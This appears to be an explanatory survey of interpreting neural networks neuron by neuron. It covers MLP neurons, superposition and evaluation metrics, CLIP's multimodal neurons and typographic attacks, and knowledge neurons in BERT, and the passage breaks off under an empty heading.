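# Track record of interpreting language models neuron by neuron

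## What a neuron is and what counts as interpreting one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It does this by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, using rules set by training rather than written by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers do. The most direct approach is to take the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, and state what makes each one respond and what its response changes. If that worked for every neuron, a person could in principle follow a model's computation step by step and check it for things that never show up in the model's text.

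Hopes for interpreting single neurons rose in 2017. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network produce positive or negative reviews, respectively. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) suggested that such units are a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next.

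That network had an older, recurrent design. Today's language models are transformers, and most work on their neurons concerns one kind of layer.

### Inside an MLP layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately. Each layer computes something from the token's vector and adds the result back, so the vector is a running sum of what the layers have contributed, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts each token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

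The MLP layer first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of input weights, which yields a longer list of numbers, often four times as long. It then applies a nonlinearity to each number in that list. The simplest nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A matrix of output weights finally brings the list back to its original length. A neuron is one position in the longer list, and its activation is the number at that position after the nonlinearity. Leaving out constant offsets, the layer computes

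MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

where x is the incoming vector, f is the nonlinearity, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i and vᵢ its output weights. The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in much the same direction as kᵢ. If it comes to 2.5, ReLU leaves it alone and the neuron adds 2.5 times vᵢ to the residual stream. If it comes to −1, the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing.

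Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this formula as a memory. A neuron's input weights are a key that detects some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value that the layer adds when the pattern is present. The value may favour particular next words. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 passages that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

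The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token each value favoured most with the word that came next in the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, and matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is thousands of times better than chance, but a value's favoured token still doesn't reliably predict the next word. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so one neuron's contribution is usually one of hundreds added together. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's favoured token was not the favourite of any single neuron in it.

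### Gated neurons, and why their sign matters

Most current models use a variant that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put forward for transformers. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

activation = Swish(x · g) × (x · u)

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It passes large positive numbers almost unchanged, maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When it is open, the second factor determines the activation's size and sign.

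A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the residual stream or leave the stream alone. A gated neuron can also subtract it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose input and output weights both correspond to the word "review". When the gate detects this, the neuron pushes the residual stream further towards "review" if the stream already points that way. If the stream points away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes it further away. The models studied in the paper, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, all have gated neurons.

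The two signs can be less related than in that example. When the gate is wide open, the activation is roughly the product of two numbers, and any product ab equals ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]. A large positive activation therefore means that x lines up with the sum of the two sets of input weights, and a large negative one means that x lines up with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that these two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they count every gated neuron as two units, one per sign. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise write a plus or a minus after a neuron's number. A description of a gated neuron that ignores the sign may treat two unrelated things as one.

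### Why neurons and not some other directions

A layer's activations form a vector, whose coordinates depend on the choice of axes. The default axes, one per neuron, don't obviously deserve special attention, and in some parts of a network they are arbitrary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could multiply a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix, reverse the change in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically, so no single coordinate of those vectors is special.

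When a layer applies an elementwise nonlinearity, one that acts on each number separately, rotating its axes changes what it computes. For example, in a layer with two neurons, ReLU turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). Because the result depends on the axes along which the network applies ReLU, those axes are called a privileged basis. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not, and neither does the MLP layer's output after the output weights have mixed the neurons together.

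*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the nonlinearity causes internal vectors to align with particular axes. Bird trained tiny image networks with nonlinearities built to act along unusual axes. After training, the internal vectors clustered around those axes and showed no alignment with the ordinary ones. These networks are far from language models, but the experiment isolates the cause well. A privileged basis is a reason to look at neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each one will mean something.

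### Polysemanticity and superposition

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Geva and colleagues found a hint of polysemanticity in the neurons they sampled. Annotators identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, even though they looked only at the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly.

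The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a network small enough to inspect completely. They gave it five input features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more of them, at angles to one another. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. The interference does little harm if features rarely occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it.

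Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security". Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but all three also fired on plenty of unrelated text. Their summed activations, however, separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

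A short label for any of those three neurons would be wrong or badly incomplete. The concept also has no neuron of its own, so a person could read the label of every neuron in the layer and never learn that the layer detects "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found better candidates for single-concept neurons in the middle layers, such as a neuron for French text. They don't consider even that case proven, because ruling out a rare second trigger would require searching billions of tokens.

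Researchers responded by building new units to study in place of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of a very large number, then reconstructs the activations from those few. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, in the hope that each unit will stand for one concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explored an alternative called a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. The language model stays frozen during this training, which can take up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The units of both networks are learned features. They largely displaced neurons, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly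 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that their advantage was small.

### Three questions to ask of any interpretation

"This neuron is about months" can be true in a weak sense and useless in every other. Three questions separate the cases:

1. Does the interpretation predict when the neuron fires, and when it does not?
2. Does changing the neuron change the model's behaviour as the interpretation implies?
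3. What share of the model's neurons, or of some behaviour, do the interpretations cover?

The answers can differ for the same neuron, as an invented example shows. Suppose the proposed explanation for a neuron is "names of months". In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 160 are names of months. The neuron fires on 200 tokens, and 120 of those are names of months.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all the text it describes and only on that text. Precision is the share of the explanation's predictions that come true: 120 of 160, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the neuron's firing that the explanation accounts for: 120 of 200, or 0.60. The other 80 firings might fall on chess moves. (Gurnee and colleagues use the two words the other way round, because they treat the neuron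 as a detector of the concept and score the neuron.)

Many studies skip this count and look only at a neuron's strongest activations. If the top 20 are all names of months, the explanation looks perfect and the chess moves never come up. "Words to do with time" would look perfect too. If the sample contains 2,400 such words and the neuron fires only on the 120 months among them, the precision of that broader explanation is 0.05, but the top 20 would not show this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron for pets. Checking only strong activations measures recall alone, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". They compared 18 ways of scoring explanations and found only five that reliably gave lower scores to explanations that were too broad or too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fired on a wide range of unrelated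 phrases, yet in a very large sample 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Predicting a neuron's activation also doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or with its average to see how the output changes. The average is often safer because the neuron's activation may seldom be zero. Suppose the intact model completes "The month after April is" with "May" at a probability of 0.80, and ablating the invented neuron lowers this to 0.78. The neuron hardly matters for this task, even though the explanation predicted its activity fairly well.

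If the effect is small, the model may ignore the neuron, or other neurons may carry the same information. Many other neurons carried the same information as the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained one sentiment classifier on all the network's units and another on all except the sentiment neuron. On a standard set of film reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with the neuron and 91.87% without it. Most random sets of 100 units also did better than the sentiment neuron by itself.

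In steering, the experimenter instead multiplies an activation or sets it to a chosen value, then checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If quadrupling the invented neuron's activation makes month names much more likely after "We met in", the neuron can promote months. But the model may not rely on it to do so in ordinary text, and a large multiplier may push the activation to values that never occur there. Ablation and steering results are therefore not interchangeable, even when both are called causal evidence.

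Coverage is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a striking neuron makes a good example even if few others are like it. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, a quarter of one percent of their model's total. Some neurons may have nothing to describe. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) found many neurons in the OPT family of models that never activated on a large and varied body of text.

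A neuron's share of a behaviour is measured by how much the behaviour changes when the neuron is silenced. If silencing the invented neuron alone barely changes the probability of "May", but silencing it together with 30 others that respond to months lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.30, the group accounts for much of the behaviour and the single neuron for very little. Accounting for a behaviour with one neuron is harder in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated one French neuron in a model with about 12,000 neurons, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Ablating one in a model with about 524,000 neurons raised it by 0.2%.

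## CLIP neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and text

The sentiment neuron tracked one property in one kind of text. Four years later, researchers at OpenAI described neurons with a much wider range in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training on pairs from the internet moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together in direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can then sort pictures into new categories without further training. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the category whose caption vector is closest to the picture's.

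These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, so the text they respond to is made of pixels that form letters, as in a photograph of a shop sign. Findings about them therefore apply to language models only by analogy.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined four versions of CLIP and concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer, and slides small filters across the picture. Each neuron is one of these filters and has an activation at every position in the picture. The study looked at the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

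### How the researchers characterised a neuron

Goh and colleagues first looked at the pictures in a large dataset that activated each neuron most. They also synthesised pictures by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, this method tends to blend them into nonsense or show only one, so the researchers added a term that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. Finally, they rendered English words as images and noted which words activated the neuron most.

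The researchers used this evidence to classify 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and another 18% polysemantic but partly interpretable. The remaining 6% made no sense to them. These are the researchers' own judgments, based almost entirely on strong activations, which can make a neuron look simpler than it is.

The team examined a few neurons more carefully by dividing each neuron's whole range of activation into equal intervals, sampling pictures from each interval, and having a person sort the pictures into categories without seeing the activations. One of these neurons responded to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly.

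A neuron for East Africa was harder to label. It activated most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have called it a neuron for countries and missed its response to ethnicity.

Even these plots don't show how many pictures in a category leave the neuron silent.

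### The Spider-Man neuron and its counterparts in the brain

The best-known neuron in the study is number 244, which Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh noticed while looking through the dataset pictures that activated it most. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". It also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron from Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

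"Spiders and the Spider-Man franchise" would fit the evidence better than the nickname "Spider-Man neuron", but even that label is untested at lower activations, because the sorted samples covered other neurons. The evidence does support the narrower claim that one neuron responds strongly to a photograph, a drawing and a printed word, even though the three have almost no pixels in common.

The researchers took their comparison from neuroscience. Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which lets scientists record single cells. One cell fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 others, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that responded to Halle Berry even when she wore a Catwoman mask. Researchers call these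 concept cells, and written or spoken names can trigger them too.

Most human neurons that respond selectively to a picture do not also respond to the matching written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture in the set, and only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

The cells in the brain are associative in much the same way as CLIP's neurons. The Aniston cell also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Goh and colleagues found no Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found a *Friends* neuron that responds to Aniston. They were wary of the term "concept neuron" because it invites people to read too much into the units, and they preferred to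 think of them as topic detectors. The similar response patterns give no reason to think that brains and CLIP produce them by the same mechanism.

### People, regions and emotions

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand into families, including art styles, holidays and brands. They looked most closely at the families for people, regions and emotions.

Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model examined. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. By a fairly conservative count, about 4% of the neurons in RN50-x4 were regional. These respond to a region's place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and many also respond to that region on an unlabelled world map. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

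Reading the neurons also revealed associations that nobody had been looking for. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues checked the link between Islam and terrorism using the whole layer rather than a single neuron. They compared its response to an image of the word "Terrorist" with its responses to other words. Apart from words containing "terror", the word with the closest response was "Muslims".

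The researchers also found some causal evidence for the emotion neurons. English has more words for feelings than CLIP has emotion neurons, so they used CLIP's weights to work out which neurons best matched captions such as "I feel bored". "Bored" matched a relaxation neuron plus a grumpiness neuron. They then gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the corresponding word's score went up. This is steering, but only one layer separates these neurons from the image encoder's output.

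OpenAI's researchers could trace some of CLIP's abilities to a few neurons, but not others. They built a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that used an average of only three neurons per category. The right category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low for an ImageNet classifier but high for one that uses so few neurons. The researchers also noticed that CLIP often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron or a sensible combination of neurons that represented the city.

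Some neurons responded to several things with similarly spelled names, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Building larger models does not seem to solve this problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could make sense of single units in vision models, and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to understand.

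### An apple labelled "iPod"

If the same neurons respond to an object and to its written name, putting the wrong name on an object should make CLIP more likely to misclassify it. The team stuck paper labels on household items and found that CLIP's classification often changed. CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that its confidence was higher than when it classified the apple without a label.

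Goh and colleagues measured how often such typographic attacks work by adding eight copies of a word to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same positions and style every time. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's first choice to the target category. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

The researchers found some of their words by searching for neurons sensitive to particular text. One neuron that responded to piggy banks, for instance, also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. They found the others by trying short category names until some worked, without looking at the neurons.

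| Added text | Target category | How the researchers found it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | from a neuron | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | by trying category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | from a neuron | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | from a neuron | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97% while changing about 7% of the pixels.

The attacks confirm that CLIP's response to written words is strong enough to override the object in the picture. The dollar signs are the most telling case because they do not name the target category and were chosen by interpreting a neuron. The behaviour this interpretation predicted occurred more than a third of the time.

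The evidence that these particular neurons cause the effect is weaker, because the experiment changed the pictures without directly changing the neurons. Silencing the piggy-bank neuron and repeating the attack would have shown whether the dollar signs work through it. The general prediction that such attacks would work also didn't require studying neurons. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who had first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, proposed the attacks once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify pictures.

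A classifier that has to choose one category may call an apple with an "iPod" label an iPod even if it also recognises the apple, so it is unclear whether that answer should count as a mistake. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a similar conflict using colour words printed in ink of another colour. CLIP matched 88 of 90 images correctly when the candidate captions were about the word ("The text says X"), but only 18 when they were about the ink ("Written in X color"). It favoured the ink colour over the word only when the text became hard to read.

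Models released after 2021 still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that such attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across the 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark.

### What happens when researchers remove the neurons' effects

Other versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a class token, whose final vector becomes the vector for the whole picture. These models have the kind of MLP neurons described in the previous section, which makes them more similar to language models.

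In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) tried to describe these neurons by their effect on the output. Two obvious measures of this effect didn't work well. A neuron's direct contribution to the final vector is negligible. Its indirect effect, the total change in the output from ablating the neuron, is hard to interpret because many neurons carry the same information and later layers compensate for the loss.

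They therefore singled out one route. A neuron adds something to the vector of a patch, and attention heads in later layers copy some of it to the class token. (An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own rule for which tokens to copy from and what to copy.) Leaving out normalisation, the neuron's effect along this route is a sum over all tokens i and all later heads h:

effect = Σ pᵢ · aᵢₕ · (P Wₕ v)

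Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, and aᵢₕ is the share of attention that the class token gives to token i in head h. The part in brackets is the same for every picture. In it, v holds the neuron's output weights, Wₕ is the matrix that head h applies to what it copies, and P maps the result into the space that pictures share with captions. If the activation is 2 and the attention share is 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 times that fixed vector.

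Gandelsman and colleagues replaced these effects with their averages for all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer model, which reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Ablating the same neurons in the ordinary way reduced it only to 52.3%. The first figure is lower because later layers could not adjust, so it reflects how much of the final vector came from these effects. The second is closer to how the model would perform without the neurons.

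Each neuron had a large effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, and it pushed the output in roughly the same direction each time. Since CLIP represents captions in the same space, the researchers could write that direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. They described one neuron with "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affected most showed both cars and boats. But they needed 128 texts per neuron, rather than a single label like "Spider-Man", to get close to the model's original accuracy from the descriptions alone.

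They also ran a test with the controls that the label experiment lacked. For a pair of categories, they found words that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong category, then had an image generator draw the right object among the things those words name. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7% of dog pictures as deer. The rate was 0.3% with words from random neurons and 3.3% with words chosen by similarity alone, without using neurons. On four other pairs the success rate was between 5.3% and 8.0%, and for birds and frogs the lead over similar words (8.0% to 5.0%) was smaller than the variation between runs. The descriptions contain some information about what CLIP will misclassify, but most of the pictures built from them didn't cause the intended error.

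### The attention heads that carry written words

Work on how CLIP reads text in images has since moved from neurons to attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong label on ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to identify the object and another to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while attention layers added information about the word abruptly in the second half of the network. The MLP layers tended to reduce the accuracy of both classifiers.

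The researchers then ranked the heads by how much attention they paid to the text in a picture. Starting with the highest-ranked head, they stopped heads from writing to the class token, keeping each change only if it improved accuracy on labelled pictures and reduced it little on ordinary ones. They selected at most 10.1% of a model's heads this way. Blocking these writes raised accuracy on the labelled photographs by 17 to 22 percentage points across five models and changed accuracy on unlabelled ones by less than one point. Goh and colleagues did not report this kind of causal test for their neurons.

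Hufe and colleagues measured only what reaches the class token, so neurons may still help with reading by determining what a word means on the patches where it appears, before the heads copy the result. Gandelsman and colleagues traced this route. All of these models are transformers, so none of this work tests the Spider-Man neuron itself.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse network on the outputs of the attention heads in the last fifth of each model, so that every head had its own set of learned features. In some heads the features responded to pictures of similar objects, while in others they responded to pictures that had nothing in common except the presence of text. Suppressing the text heads in five models raised average accuracy on a set of photographs of objects with written labels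 from 45.6% to 82.4%, and lowered it on ordinary pictures by one percentage point. With a different rule for choosing heads, accuracy on a second set rose from 55.1% to 70.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.4 points. Hufe and colleagues' method reached 63.7% and 66.1% on the two sets in the same comparison.

### Image-to-word neurons in a text-only model

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters that was trained only on text. An image encoder trained without language processed the pictures, and a single matrix, trained on captions, converted its output into vectors that GPT-J could take as input. The combined system could write captions even though GPT-J's weights stayed frozen.

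The words nearest to the converted patches fitted the picture no better than words nearest to random vectors. The matrix was therefore not turning each patch into something close to the right word, and the translation from picture to language had to take place inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons involved, they took the first noun in each caption, say "horse", and gave every neuron a score:

score = activation × (change in the noun's score per unit change in activation)

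Each neuron's score estimates how much less strongly the model would predict the noun if the neuron were ablated. The researchers then identified the words that the neuron's output weights favour. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses, and its output weights favoured "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Across 12 kinds of object, the areas where high-scoring neurons were active matched the object's outline better than the areas where random neurons from the same layers were active.

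Only about half of the high-scoring neurons favoured mostly real English words. In the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), the top neuron for one picture favours fragments such as "onds", "rog" and "lys", which don't reveal what it contributes to the caption.

Ablation supported the scores. Silencing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for a picture, about 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Silencing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged. The caption therefore depends on the group that includes the horse neuron, but because the experiment silenced the whole group together, it doesn't show what the horse neuron does alone.

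## Knowledge neurons in BERT: how single facts were located

The neurons described so far respond to a subject, such as spiders, horses or French. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few MLP neurons express a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and called these knowledge neurons. If each fact has its own neurons, a person could correct an outdated fact or delete a private one by changing a few weights, without retraining the model. Researchers still pursue versions of the idea. For example, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes neurons in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that each match one entity rather than one fact, and reports weaker signs of such neurons in other models.

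### From patterns in text to facts

The proposal builds on Geva and colleagues' view of MLP layers as key-value memories. Their experiments gave some reason to look for facts in the later layers. In layers 1 to 9 of their 16-layer model, annotators found mostly superficial patterns, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning. One neuron in layer 10 responded to text about something being part of a larger whole, such as an athlete in a team or a film on a list, which is close to the kind of relation recorded in a database of facts.

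The same experiments gave reasons to doubt that one neuron could supply a fact. Geva and colleagues picked out the 100 neurons whose output weights most strongly favoured a single token. For 54 of them, that token did not come next in any of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. When a single neuron's top token matched that of its whole layer, the next word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. They suggested that single neurons might store very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons at once. They expected their findings to apply to BERT too but did not test this.

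### Scoring a neuron's contribution to an answer

BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Dai and colleagues used a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in all. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and turned it into a sentence with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is …". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had used the same kind of test to compare the factual knowledge stored in different models, based on how highly each one ranked the right word.

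For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the position of the gap with a method called integrated gradients:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's activation on the prompt, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that one activation, and P′ is the slope of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation goes from 0 to w. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the slope at 20 evenly spaced points.

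Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. With the neuron at zero, BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.30. The probability rises steadily to 0.50 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. The slope is 0.20 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 2, which averages 0.10, so the score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. A score based only on the slope at the real activation would be zero, wrongly implying that the neuron contributes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to avoid this mistake when measuring how much each input to a network, such as a pixel, contributes to the output.

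The score of 0.20 necessarily equals the difference between 0.50 and 0.30. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the real values and the output at the starting point. Dai and colleagues' formula changes only one neuron, so its score is how far ablating that neuron alone would lower the probability. The method therefore selects neurons for nearly the same effect that the later suppression test measures.

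### Keeping the neurons that paraphrases share

A neuron unrelated to a fact may still score highly because of a sentence's grammar or one of its words. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact would share the neurons that express the fact but not these unrelated ones. They took their wordings from ParaRel, an expert-made collection of paraphrases such as "X was written in Y", "The language of X is Y" and "X was a Y-language work". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced ParaRel and reported 95.5% human agreement on a sample of its paraphrases. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four wordings, which left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

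For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. If the highest score was 0.20, for example, a neuron needed more than 0.04. The paper then kept only the neurons selected on more than a set share of the fact's prompts. This share started at 70%, so if a fact had nine prompts, a neuron had to be selected on at least seven. For each relation, the paper raised or lowered the share in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

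The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers. The tuning guaranteed an average between two and five, so the 4.13 average isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons to express a fact.

The overlap between facts is more informative, because the tuning did not determine it. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same filter but scored each neuron by its activation. This found 3.96 neurons per fact, but even facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average. Integrated gradients evidently left out neurons that are active on almost any prompt.

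Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, which is a lot if each neuron is supposed to belong to one fact. A neuron that appears in the sets for both Ireland's capital and France's is unlikely to determine whether BERT predicts Dublin or Paris. It may respond to questions about capitals, or make city names more likely in general.

### Silencing and amplifying the neurons

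Dai and colleagues then changed each fact's neurons and recorded the average relative change in the probability of the right answer.

| Change | Knowledge neurons | Baseline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The knowledge neurons had effects in the expected direction across the relations. An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, found broadly similar effects in a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, with slightly more disturbance to unrelated facts. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), however, zeroing the neurons this method identified raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of 20 prompts.

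The gap between the two columns is wide, but the baseline was easy to beat. The baseline neurons were chosen for being active, regardless of their effect on the answer, while the knowledge neurons were chosen because silencing them makes that answer less likely. Dai and colleagues don't mention holding out any prompts for the test. The result does establish that a handful of neurons out of 36,864 can have a sizeable influence on an answer across several wordings of the same question.

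Researchers disagreed almost at once about whether this showed where the fact is stored. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recommended the paper's first version in a forum post, *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, as probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied that the correct answer kept most of its probability without the neurons (it fell by about 40% in that version), so they could not contain everything the model knew about the question. Christiano also thought the amplification result was slight evidence against the idea that the neurons store the fact. Amplifying any neuron with a large gradient on a prompt will raise the answer's probability, whereas a model that was looking up a stored fact would gain less from a stronger signal. Hubinger added a note to the post calling this scepticism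 "quite reasonable".

Lowering an answer's probability also doesn't necessarily change which answer BERT gives. If "Dublin" falls by 29%, from 0.60 to about 0.43, and the next candidate has 0.20, BERT still answers "Dublin". Dai and colleagues did not report how often silencing the neurons changed the answer.

BERT probably got many of the facts wrong to begin with. ParaRel's relations come from a larger collection called T-REx, and *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's first choice was right for 32.5% of the T-REx facts. A fall from 0.010 to 0.007 on a fact BERT gets wrong counts as much in the average as a fall from 0.60 to 0.43 on one it gets right. BERT can also get a fact right without knowing it. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, notes that BERT can guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording, and that its accuracy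 drops sharply when a prompt contains a negation.

### What activates the neurons

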